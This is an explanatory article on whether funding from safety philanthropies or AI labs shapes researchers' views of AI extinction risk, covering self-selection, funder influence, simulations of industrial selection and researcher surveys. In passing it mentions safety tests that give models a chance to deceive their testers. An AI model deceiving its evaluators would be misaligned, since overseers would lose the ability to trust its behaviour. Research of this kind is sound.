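# Self-selection versus funding influence in researchers' views on AI risk

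## The dispute over money and views on AI risk

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the technology could cause human extinction or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Those whose salaries or grants come from philanthropies concerned with AI safety tend to express more worry than other researchers. The funding may have shaped their views, or they may have already been worried and sought employers who shared their concern. Both could be true at once, to different degrees for different people.

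In early 2024, a research group called AI Impacts published a large survey of AI researchers' expectations, which drew complaints almost immediately. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts had taken money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide where money and time will do the most good, and that counts the dangers of AI among its main causes. Some researchers suspected that the donors' views had influenced the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questionnaire but declined to fill it in because he thought many of its questions assumed the existential-risk perspective. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that she had written at length on the counterarguments to AI extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied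 more than outsiders supposed.

### The positions in autumn 2026

In September 2026 this dispute among specialists entered US national politics. Jacob Coxon, a software engineer, resigned from Anthropic, one of the frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable AI models), and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with humanity's safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the companies to slow down. Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reported that President Trump called the fears a hoax. Much of the argument that followed was about the motives of the people giving the warnings.

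Critics close to the administration argued that philanthropic money creates alarm about AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, described the organisations around effective altruism as a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for rules that would handicap American companies, according to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. A memo by another Trump adviser, obtained by Curi and Caputo (2026) for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, blamed the movement for having "built the AI-doom pipeline". Wojick makes the argument most bluntly in *Searching for Relevance, Cash, and the Means to Control All*, claiming that donors pay groups to deal with a danger, the groups then publicise it, and a bigger scare brings in more money. His column is advocacy, and it names nobody whose opinion changed after a grant. The Stanford Review's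 *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* goes into more detail, tracing the past jobs, donations and funders of the people behind a July open letter that asked government to slow AI development. But people who were already worried and sought each other out would also share donors and former employers.

Other critics argued that lab executives warn of danger in order to sell. An April column in The Straits Times, *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". On the left, Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who speak of extinction are asserting the supreme importance of their own work and its claim on investment, and that the talk distracts from harm AI is already doing. Another version of the criticism is that the labs want rules only a few large companies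 could meet, which economists call regulatory capture. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* credited the executives with "some legitimate concern but also financial self-interest", since excitement helps a company about to sell shares to the public and a slower pace suits one that is struggling to finance and build its data centres.

In the most careful version of the argument that AI warnings are sales pitches, the warnings can be sincere. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a sincere warning can still advertise the product, since investors and customers want the most powerful technology and nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. If that is right, it still doesn't show whether money shaped the belief, because an executive whose sincere fears help sales may have held them for twenty years.

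People within the AI safety world have made nearly the opposite complaint, that lab pay encourages employees to play down risk. The essay *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* points out that nearly all lab employees receive much of their pay in shares, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to release. The shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so anyone who warns of danger puts their own money at risk. The essay proposes paying these evaluators in cash instead. Joe Carlsmith, who moved from a safety funder to Anthropic in 2025, conceded part of the point in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He accepted shares, intended to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares fall, and acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter asked why someone whose job included evaluating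 the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, should stand to lose a fortune if the evaluation went badly.

Lab money could produce both too much alarm and too little, because the two complaints concern different statements. A speech about the dangers of AI in general may raise a lab's share price by advertising what the technology can do, while a finding that a model due for release next month is unsafe delays revenue. An employee with shares could have a reason to give the speech and to avoid the finding.

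Defenders replied that the worry came before the money. In October, Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, dismissed the talk of corporate scheming as plainly false. He argued that experts without ties to the big companies are as concerned as those inside them, that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be very stupid. This is a strong reply to the sales charge but a weaker one to Sacks, because a researcher with no company tie may still depend on a safety funder, meaning a philanthropic body that pays for work on reducing severe risks from AI. Two of Alexander's examples, Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI and founded nonprofits, which commonly depend on donations.

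### Who pays AI researchers

Frontier labs, safety funders, universities and governments pay for most of the field. Frontier labs pay salaries and shares, and the shares can be worth a great deal. By Alexander's account, Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI. Safety funders pay for nonprofits, university projects and some journalism. The best known is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. Its founding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Universities pay professors, and governments fund academic research through bodies such as the US National Science Foundation. A few governments also employ people to study AI risk directly, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute.

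These categories overlap so much that the phrase "paid by the safety community" has no single meaning. For example, a researcher at Anthropic who looks for dangerous behaviour in the company's models works on the same problems as someone with a grant from Coefficient Giving, and may have the same friends, but she gets her salary and shares from an AI lab. Whether she counts as part of the safety community or part of industry depends on whether researchers are grouped by subject or by who pays them.

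The donors also have financial ties to the labs. Moskovitz was an early holder of Anthropic shares, and Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites Forbes estimates that he and Tuna moved a stake worth some $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle, and that the stake is at most 0.8% of the company. At the $965 billion valuation Anthropic reached in May 2026, 0.8% would be worth more than $7 billion. Moskovitz says the foundation holds all the shares and he does not benefit from them personally. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, has alleged something much more serious, a loop in which publicity about AI doom raises the value of the shares and the shares fund METR, a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models. Protos repeated the allegation without checking it. The head of Coefficient Giving has denied that the shares went to his organisation, and METR says it takes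 no payment from labs, although they give it free use of their models for testing. Whether or not the allegation is true, a foundation with Anthropic shares grows richer when Anthropic does well, so raising the alarm about AI is not its only incentive.

Money has also gone in the other direction. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, was once Amodei's roommate and is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Karnofsky also works at Anthropic. The next safety funding may come from the labs' own employees. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht expects many employees who care about AI safety to become very rich when their companies go public, and many of them to spend the proceeds on changing AI policy. Researchers with grants from these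 donors would be indirectly funded by the labs.

Dismissing every view on AI held by someone with a financial interest would leave few views, because professors and critics of safety funding can have such interests too. Alexander counts Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, among the experts with no affiliation to a major company, but Hinton says he worked at Google until 2023. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and is not worried about extinction, runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. Among the prominent critics of safety funding, Sacks invests in technology companies, and Shyam Sankar, who accuses effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, is chief technology officer of the software company Palantir.

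### Ways in which money and opinion come to match

*Self-selection* occurs when researchers choose employers or funders whose outlook matches views they already hold. Forlini (2026) describes this pattern in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, writing that many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they already believed that AI could bring both great benefit and great harm.

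In *funder selection*, funders and employers pick people or projects whose existing views or methods suit them, as the editor of a fishing magazine hires columnists who already fish. Neither this nor self-selection changes anyone's opinion.

*Funding influence* is a change in a person's view caused by the source of their pay, grant or shares. For example, a car salesman who had no preference among makes might spend five years at a Toyota dealership and come to believe sincerely that Toyotas are the best cars. This definition is narrower than the one critics often use. If someone reads a book that a donor paid for and finds it convincing, the donor's money has affected her opinion, but through an argument. She has no conflict of interest, because she receives nothing from the donor and has nothing to lose by disagreeing.

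With *selective exit*, people who disagree with an employer leave, so the views of those who stay become more alike. If the waiters who dislike a restaurant's no-tipping rule quit, the rule will be more popular among the remaining staff, even though no one has changed their mind. Free Press Journal describes a possible case at Google DeepMind, where two safety researchers left within weeks of each other in 2026, both voicing serious concern about where AI was heading, and one joined METR. Departures like these would make the lab's remaining staff look calmer and METR's staff look more worried.

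All of this concerns the *held view*, which is what a person believes. The *stated view* is what they say when an employer, funder or audience may hear. Pay could easily change the stated view without changing the held view, and a survey or an interview records only the stated view.

### What a "view on risk" can mean

Critics and defenders often argue about different things because "views on AI risk" can mean at least three things. The first is a *risk estimate*, the probability a person gives that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The second is trust in companies, or whether a person expects a given lab to notice danger and act on it. The third is the policy a person prefers, such as a pause, a licensing system or no new rules.

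People combine these beliefs in different ways. GZERO Media reported that in the week after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at around 10%. Hubinger kept his job, so the two men seem to differ less about the danger than about whether working at Anthropic is a sensible response to it. GZERO Media's own commentary dismissed extinction as a vague prospect but still called for regulation, on the grounds that criminals and hostile governments already misuse AI.

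Money may affect researchers' risk estimates, their trust in their own company and their policy positions differently. Shares in a lab might leave an employee's estimate of the risk at 10% but make her more willing to believe that her own company will handle the problem well. A grant for policy work might leave the recipient's estimate unchanged but make it awkward to oppose the policy that the funder favours. A finding about one of these beliefs should therefore not be treated as a finding about the others. In particular, a stable risk estimate does not prove that pay has had no effect.

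### Why the answer matters to someone weighing testimony

Most people cannot check the technical arguments about AI, so they must decide how much to trust researchers who say they are frightened or unafraid. If money changed the researchers' views, their testimony should count for less. Suppose, using invented figures, that a researcher with no financial interest would call AI dangerous 80% of the time if it were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were not. Her warning is then four times as likely if AI is dangerous than if it is not. Now suppose that funding leads half of all researchers to warn regardless of what they find. A warning then comes 90% of the time if AI is dangerous and 60% of the time if it is not, so it is only one and a half times as likely. It is still evidence, and may be correct, but a listener learns much less from it. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from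 people who own shares in an AI lab.

If a researcher held her view before she was funded, she would have said the same thing without the money, so listeners have no reason to discount her view because of it. They can judge her by her reasons and her record, as they would anyone else. The view could still be wrong, since she may have picked it up at nineteen from a website or friends.

The group may also be unrepresentative, in which case self-selection does mislead. If only worried people apply to an organisation, everyone there will be worried, and a listener learns hardly more from forty of them agreeing than from hearing one. He would need to know how many other researchers considered the same arguments, were unpersuaded and went to work on something else.

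## How choice, selection by funders and influence produce the same correlation

The effect of funding on a researcher's view is the difference between the view she holds with a funder and the view she would hold, at the same date, without one. Nobody can observe the second view. Suppose a researcher at a safety nonprofit puts the risk at 20%. If she would have said 15% had she stayed at her university, the job raised her estimate by 5 points. The effect is zero if she would have said 20% there too, even if she agrees closely with her funders.

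Without the nonprofit, she would have had some other income, so the size of its influence on her estimate depends on the alternative. It might raise her estimate by 5 points compared with a university post and by 9 points compared with a job at a frontier lab.

### What the gap between two groups contains

Since nobody lives both lives, researchers compare groups. Call the average estimate among people with safety funding F, and the average among people without it U. A survey gives the gap, F − U. Now bring in a number that no survey can supply, F₀, the average that the funded people would have given without their funding. Subtracting it and adding it back changes nothing, so:

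F − U = (F − F₀) + (F₀ − U)

F − F₀ is the effect of funding on the people who have it. F₀ − U is the gap that would exist between the two groups without any funding, and it comes from who ended up in which group. If F is 18% and U is 8%, the survey results show a gap of 10 points whatever the value of F₀. If F₀ is 15%, 3 of those points come from influence and 7 from prior difference. If F₀ is 9%, 9 come from influence and 1 from prior difference.

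The comparison group usually has an employer or funder too. The gap in views between a nonprofit's staff and a lab's staff equals the nonprofit's effect on its staff, minus the lab's effect on its staff, plus the difference the two staffs would have shown with neither employer. Influence that shifts both groups by the same amount therefore doesn't change the gap. If working closely with powerful models added 5 points to everyone's risk estimate at both places, the gap would stay the same even though both jobs had changed people's minds.

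### Four histories with the same ending

In an invented example, half of 200 researchers put the risk at 20% and half at 4%, for an average of 12%. A lab employs 100 of them and a safety nonprofit employs the other 100. Some years later, a survey finds an average of 16.8% at the nonprofit and 7.2% at the lab, a gap of 9.6 points. At least four different sequences of events could have produced this gap.

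With *sorting alone*, nobody changes their mind, but 80% of the worried researchers join the nonprofit and 80% of the unworried join the lab. The nonprofit then has 80 people at 20% and 20 people at 4%, which averages 16.8%, and the lab has the reverse, which averages 7.2%. The survey results would be the same whether researchers chose their employer (self-selection) or the employer chose them (funder selection), for example if all 200 applied to the nonprofit and it mostly hired the worried ones.

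With *influence alone*, each employer starts with 50 worried and 50 unworried people, so both averages begin at 12%. The nonprofit's average then rises by 4.8 points and the lab's falls by 4.8. Lab work might cut every estimate by two fifths, from 20% to 12% and from 4% to 2.4%, while nonprofit work raises every estimate by two fifths, to 28% and 5.6%. The lab's effect cannot be the same number of points for everyone, because subtracting 4.8 points from 4% would give a negative probability.

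In a *mixture*, only 65% of each camp goes to the employer that suits it. The nonprofit's average starts at 14.4% and the lab's at 9.6%, a difference that is half of the final gap. Influence then raises the nonprofit's average by 2.4 points and lowers the lab's by the same amount, which adds the other half.

With *exit*, 12% of each staff is again worried at the start. Over the years, 30 worried people leave the lab for the nonprofit and 30 unworried people go the other way. The nonprofit ends with 80 worried staff and the lab with 20, as under sorting, and again no one has changed their mind.

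Measurements taken when people start work and again years later would tell the histories apart, provided that they follow individuals:

| History | Gap between the staffs at the start | Gap years later | Average change in a person's own estimate | People who switched employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting alone | 9.6 points | 9.6 points | None | 0 |
| Influence alone | 0 | 9.6 points | Up 4.8 at the nonprofit, down 4.8 at the lab | 0 |
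| Mixture | 4.8 points | 9.6 points | Up 2.4 at the nonprofit, down 2.4 at the lab | 0 |
| Exit | 0 | 9.6 points | None | 60 |

Influence and exit have the same values in the first two columns. A team that surveyed whoever worked at each place on the two dates would find no gap on the first date and a gap on the second, and might well conclude that the employers had changed people's minds. Dropping the leavers from the data doesn't fix this. Of the lab's original 100 staff, 70 remain after the exits, 20 of them worried and 50 not, and their average is about 8.6%. That looks like a fall of more than 3 points from the original 12%, though all 70 still believe what they believed when they were hired.

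In this simplified world, the individual answers from a single survey would be enough to distinguish sorting from influence, because after sorting everyone still answers 4% or 20%. Real researchers don't start from two known values, so the spread of their answers doesn't distinguish the two.

Using before-and-after data to measure influence requires assuming that the two groups' views would have changed by the same amount without any influence from their employers. Suppose that sorting alone is at work, and an alarming accident adds 5 points to the estimate of every worried researcher, wherever she works, but doesn't change the estimates of the unworried. The nonprofit's average rises by 4 points and the lab's by 1, so the gap widens from 9.6 to 12.6 points. A study of changes would wrongly attribute those 3 points to the employers' influence. This matters for AI in particular because there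 has been a lot of news to react to since 2022, and people who already took the danger seriously may have reacted more.

Measuring researchers' views for the first time on their first day of work can also make funding influence look like self-selection. A doctoral student who hopes for a grant may begin to adopt the funder's views a year before she applies, and that shift would then be recorded as a view she brought with her.

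### How a job could change a view

Critics who say funding influences researchers' views usually have motivated reasoning in mind. A person who wants a conclusion to be true examines the evidence against it more closely than the evidence for it. Suppose an employee whose shares would fall if her lab delayed a model reads two reports about that model. She accepts the reassuring one on a first reading but spends an afternoon looking for flaws in the alarming one. Most reports have flaws, so she finds one. She hasn't lied, and each step would look reasonable to a colleague. A nonprofit researcher whose next grant depends on the danger being real could accept the alarming report just as readily and look for flaws in the reassuring one.

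Some published research on technology shows the uneven standard, though it doesn't establish the motive. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compared the statistical tests in studies of Facebook. Researchers inside Meta, which owns Facebook, used a lenient threshold when they measured benefits to well-being. Studies that Meta ran with outside academics on possible harm to the 2020 US election corrected more strictly for running many tests at once. One of these found that leaving the platform cut votes for Trump by 2.6%, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. It would have counted as an effect under the standard applied to benefits. Statisticians can defend either threshold, so a researcher could choose the one that suits their preference and still feel scrupulous.

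Gratitude may also bring researchers' views closer to their funders'. According to *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020), even small favours trigger a wish to return them, and such biases do not imply that a person lacks integrity. So when a researcher offers the common defence that she would never sell her opinion, she may be telling the truth about her character, but this is little evidence about whether a grant affected her judgement.

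A job can also change a researcher's views through colleagues and information. A new employee at a lab may see a model months before the public does and learn that it is more capable, or clumsier, than she expected. A new employee at a safety nonprofit may hear a careful argument, never mentioned at her university, about how a system could deceive its testers. If either changes her estimate as a result, the job caused the change, so it counts toward F − F₀. The change need not be a bias. Medical students come to believe in germs through their training, and people don't discount a doctor's advice on washing hands for that reason.

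One way to separate learning from bias is to ask whether someone who saw the same evidence, but had no money at stake, would have changed their mind as much. If so, the pay doesn't explain the change. Learning and bias are harder to separate when the information is good but one-sided. Someone who hears twenty strong arguments for danger from colleagues, and two weak ones against, may weigh them all fairly and still end up more worried than the full evidence warrants. Likewise, someone in a lab where everyone can recite how earlier alarms came to nothing may end up not worried enough.

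Identity could tie researchers' views to their jobs even when little money is involved. After five years, a person who introduces herself as an AI safety researcher has friends and perhaps a spouse from the same circle, and to decide that the danger is slight, she would have to decide that those years were a mistake. An engineer who has spent five years building models would also find it hard to conclude that he should not have built them. But many people in AI safety called themselves effective altruists before any funder had heard of them. Their identity led them to the job, so it is part of sorting.

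Fear of losing pay most directly affects what researchers say they believe. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) describes a "chilling effect" from companies' power over individual academic careers. This can happen without anyone making a threat. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues cite Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics whom, by their account, Google fired after she refused to retract a paper about problems with large language models. Other employees could learn of the firing from the news. A grant recipient at a safety nonprofit has a milder version of the same worry if most of the money in her speciality comes from one foundation, because offending it could leave her with nowhere else to apply. Psychologists have assigned people a side to argue to test whether they come to believe what they keep saying.

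These routes should have different effects after someone leaves a job. An employee who kept quiet out of fear should become more outspoken within months of her pay stopping. If owning shares biased her reasoning, the bias should weaken when she sells them. She would keep what she learned from unreleased models, and she would keep an identity formed at work as long as she kept the same friends. A change of view is therefore rather strong evidence of a financial motive if it disappears when the pay stops, but weak evidence if it outlasts the job.

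### How a funder can shift a field without changing a recipient's mind

Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that a funder is not cleared of blame even if sorting explains the whole gap. They start from a medical disaster. In the 1970s cardiologists knew that an irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks, and many inferred that drugs which steadied the heartbeat would prevent them. Bernard Lown at Harvard had proposed the idea but was cautious about it. His group gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged them by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle were more enthusiastic and judged the drugs by whether the heartbeat became regular. That takes days or weeks to establish, while a study of deaths takes years and costs far more.

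Drug companies looking for academic partners went to the enthusiasts. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate such medicines, and nobody argued for counting deaths in the three talks on measuring efficacy. The companies paid for other researchers' work instead of fighting the sceptics. Researchers they funded published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels, and during the 1980s even scientists without company funding adopted the heartbeat measure. In 1989 a large randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported that the drugs greatly increased patients' chances of dying. By one estimate the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

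Holman and Bruner found that Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he worked with industry, so the funding had not changed his opinion. Several company-funded researchers even played leading parts in the trial that exposed the drugs' danger. But when Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. This was funder selection, since they dropped a researcher whose methods no longer suited them. Colleagues with contracts of their own may also have seen it as a warning, so a single cancellation can both select out one researcher and influence others through fear.

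The money may have swayed the doctors in this historical case without their noticing. To rule that out, Holman and Bruner simulated scientists on a computer whom money cannot sway, adapting an earlier model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Twenty scientists choose between giving the drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, and withholding it, which succeeds 50% of the time, but they don't know these rates. In each round, every scientist tests the option she currently believes is better, then revises her belief by the rules of probability, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

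Three additions make the simulated field more like a real one. First, some scientists are more productive than others, running between 50 and 100 trials a round before any funding. Second, they use different methods, and a method can make one treatment look better than it is. The simulation gives each scientist her own success rate for each option, drawn from a bell curve around the true rate, so one person's honest trials might show the drug working 52% of the time and another's 41%. Third, in each round there is a 2% chance that a scientist leaves and is replaced by a newcomer, who starts with random beliefs and copies the method of an established scientist. Newcomers are more likely to copy scientists who run more trials.

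A method can favor a particular result without being shoddy. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) give an example from chemistry in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*. A team reported that an iron salt drove a certain reaction, but other groups failed to reproduce the result. The team had done nothing dishonest. Their result turned out to be caused by minuscule traces of other metals in the reagent they had bought from their supplier.

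A company now funds any scientist whose method overstates the drug's true success rate by more than a set margin. With a margin of 3 points, for instance, it funds anyone whose trials would show a success rate above 48%. The money pays for extra trials and changes nothing else, including the scientist's beliefs, method and choice of what to test.

With the extra trials, her colleagues see more results from a method that favours the drug, and they reasonably update on them. Newcomers are also more likely to copy her. If all 19 established scientists ran 75 trials a round, each would have about a 5% chance of being the one a newcomer copies. If one of them received funding for 100 extra trials, her chance would rise to about 11%, and everyone else's would fall slightly. As more scientists leave and are replaced, her method spreads through the field.

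The simulated field settled on the better option less often when the company was present, and even less often when the company spent more. This happened only when the scientists' methods differed, because if all 20 used the same method, the company had no basis for choosing among them. Varied methods were a risk even without the company, because some scientists got misleading results and passed their methods on, and the company increased that risk.

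Holman and Bruner then added an independent funder, modelled on the US National Science Foundation, that supports any scientist who runs more than 75 trials a round. This made the problem worse, because a scientist who could run only 60 trials unaided would qualify for the public grant if the company funded 20 more. The field's accuracy improved considerably when the independent funder ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* similarly proposes that universities stop counting industry money as a mark of performance, and that companies give to organisations instead of named individuals.

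The earlier formula gives a misleading result for this simulated field. The money does not change how any funded scientist thinks, so F − F₀ is zero for each of them if everyone else's behaviour stays fixed, and the whole gap between funded and unfunded scientists counts as prior difference. Yet the company has shifted the beliefs of unfunded scientists through the papers they read and the teachers they had. This alters U, the baseline for the funded group. Comparing funded with unfunded researchers therefore shows only whether the money changed an individual's view, not whether it changed what the field believes.

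In the example of the 200 invented AI researchers, 60 retire, 30 from each camp. Because grants have allowed worried researchers to train twice as many students, 40 of the 60 newcomers are worried and 20 are not. The field now has 110 worried members and 90 unworried. A survey would show that the average estimate had risen from 12% to 12.8%, even though no one had changed their mind. The next newcomers will learn from a field in which a larger share of researchers are worried.

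### Replies and extensions

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto objected that the company in the simulation knows each scientist's success rate in advance, which in reality not even the scientist knows. They suspected that this assumption was producing the result, so they built a model in which the company has to learn by trial and error. It starts out knowing nothing about 100 scientists, pays some of them, sees whether their findings suit it, and becomes more likely to fund those whose findings did. It learns nothing about scientists it has not paid. Half the time it picks at random, because a company that commits too early to a few promising scientists misses better ones.

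Contrary to their expectation, the ignorant company still disrupted the field, and when methods varied widely it could lead scientists to agree on the false conclusion. It did so solely by influencing who produced evidence. This simulation is simpler than the original, since nobody retires or trains students, methods never change, and only the scientists who receive funding in a round add to the evidence that everyone sees. But the company can afford to fund as many scientists as it likes in every round, which few real funders can, and the two researchers say they have not explored all the settings.

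They also tested a second funder that picks scientists at random. It did not cancel the company's influence, but methods had to be more varied before the company could lead the field to the wrong answer. They therefore suggested trying lotteries for research money, perhaps among proposals that have passed a quality check. Their model did not include a merit-based funder, so their comparison of lotteries with merit-based funding relies on Holman and Bruner's earlier result. They also objected that Holman and Bruner's remedy requires the independent funder to know which work companies paid for, which scientists often fail to disclose.

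In both models, variety in research methods helps the company because it gives a funder with a preference something to choose from. Philosophers of science have long recommended variety as a protection, because people who work in different ways catch each other's mistakes. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science*, accept that a field needs variety but add that the mechanisms that create it can do harm when a community fails to settle promptly on a successful theory. These drawbacks don't justify uniformity, since a field in which everyone used the same method that favoured the company would be misled even without the company's influence.

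A funder can get more out of selection by publicising the favourable results that its chosen scientists produce. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) argues that funding and publicity reinforce each other, because funding creates more favourable results to publicise. A funder can also pay for good research on a different subject. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses cases in which companies fund accurate and often high-quality research that still misleads people about what matters. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues cite Coca-Cola, which funded extensive research on obesity and lack of exercise. They think technology companies do something similar by supporting research on how users behave and neglecting the design of the product.

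Data from real research are consistent with this but do not prove it. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 articles about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals, and searched public records for links between the 1,210 authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. About half of the articles had an author with a recent link through funding, joint work or employment, but only 21% of the authors had one. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration, although some of that concentration is unavoidable when four in five authors have no link. Authors who wrote six or more of the articles almost always had a company link.

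Links to the companies were also unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves behave. Funder selection and influence would both produce this pattern. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues say they cannot tell whether company links shift scientists' priorities or whether companies pick scientists whose priorities already suit them. They also cannot tell whether company support made the prominent authors prominent or companies sought out people who already were.

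### How far the models fit AI research

AI research easily meets the condition that methods must vary. Researchers study the danger by polling experts, giving models an opportunity to deceive their testers, proving theorems about idealised agents, and documenting harm from systems already in use. Some of these methods yield more frightening results than others. A test that gives a model the chance to misbehave will sometimes catch it doing so, while a tally of last year's accidents cannot include a catastrophe that has not happened. A foundation that considers deception tests the best guide to the future will fund them, and a company that finds the tally more sensible will fund that. Neither needs a bad motive, because the selection in these models comes from the rule for choosing whom to fund, and sincere funders follow such a rule too.

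The assumption that funding increases researchers' output and influence is less certain. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) cites research by Gulbrandsen and Smeby showing that academics with industry funding publish more, but companies may prefer academics who were already prolific, so sorting could also explain this correlation. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) reports that most of Britain's most influential health scientists had no funding from the country's three largest public and charitable funders. Scientists can evidently become influential without the main funders, at least in medicine. In AI, the assumption may hold better for experiments on the most capable models, which are expensive to run and often require the developer's cooperation, than for philosophical work on the same risks, which requires little more than a salary.

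Both simulations contain one funder with a preference, but AI has several funders with conflicting preferences. The influence of safety funders and labs might partly cancel out, or each might build up its own literature, with its own methods and students. Neither simulation tests this. It is also uncertain how many of the funders are independent of each other. If newly rich lab employees become major donors to AI safety, as Leicht expects, their preferences will help decide which safety work grows. They might be more willing to fund tests that labs can use than groups that want the labs to stop. They could shape the field this way without telling any researcher what to conclude. Grants from many people with similar views could also narrow a field unintentionally, and *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* warns that communities whose viewpoints have become similar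 are more prone to confirmation bias and blind spots.

The models fit AI risk worst in assuming that scientists can run trials that bear on the right answer. Cardiologists could do this, and when researchers finally counted deaths, they had to reject the heartbeat measure. Nobody can run repeated trials of whether advanced AI causes extinction. The models therefore give no reason to think that a field shaped by safety funders overestimates the danger, or that one shaped by labs underestimates it. They do suggest that if funding had led the field to a mistaken view in either direction, the mistake could last a long time, because researchers would have no equivalent of the 1989 trial to correct them.

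## Surveys comparing researchers by employer

Academics and company researchers give nearly the same odds that AI will cause extinction, so there is no general divide between them for the mechanisms described so far to explain. They differ more over whether to trust companies. The widest gaps in risk estimates are between people who work on AI safety and everyone else, but they come from small surveys whose organisers recruited in places where people worried about AI gather. All of this evidence comes from cross-sectional surveys, in which each person is questioned once, and these can show the size of a difference but not its cause.

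### Academics and company researchers

The largest body of data comes from AI Impacts. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 people replied (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median estimate of the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5% among both academics and industry researchers.

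In a related question, respondents assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among five possible outcomes for humanity. Academics and industry researchers again gave the same median to an extremely bad outcome (5%), and also to one that was bad on balance (15%). Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about the benefits, giving 12.75% to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% among academics, and 30% to one that was good on balance, compared with 25%.

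Two groups with the same median can still differ in other ways, because the median is only the middle answer. Five people who answer 1%, 1%, 5%, 6% and 7% have the same median as five who answer 1%, 3%, 5%, 40% and 60%, but the first group's average is 4% and the second's is about 22%. A median of 5% among both academics and company researchers means that the typical member of each group gave a similar answer, but one group could still have a larger minority of very worried people.

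The categories are also too broad to settle the dispute over money. "Industry" could include anyone at a company, from OpenAI to a manufacturer that uses machine learning. The survey groups academics who have grants from safety funders with those who don't, so it doesn't show whether their views differ. It is relevant to the more general claim that working for a company makes researchers play down the risk of extinction, but it doesn't support that claim.

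The closest the survey by Grace and colleagues comes to such a comparison is a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. The median risk estimate was 9% among those who had thought about this a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little. Most people with safety funding would presumably be in the first group. Grace and colleagues note that it is unclear which causes which, since people may think about the subject a lot because it already worries them.

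They also printed a much bigger difference, which is probably a mistake. One table shows 71% of those who had thought a lot giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. But another table gives the first group a median of 5% for that outcome, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The first table also shows 41% of them giving an extremely *good* outcome more than a 10% chance. If the 41% and the 71% were swapped, the numbers are consistent, because 41% and 34% lie on either side of the 38% that Grace and colleagues report for the whole sample. On that reading, people who have thought a lot about the subject are only somewhat more worried than others.

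### The missing lab employees

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, about 10% of the people contacted replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, up from 16.2%. The median probably rose more than the mean because people prefer round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the middle answer from 5% to 10%. Unlike the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts repeatedly, the two rounds drew separate samples, so the rise does not necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

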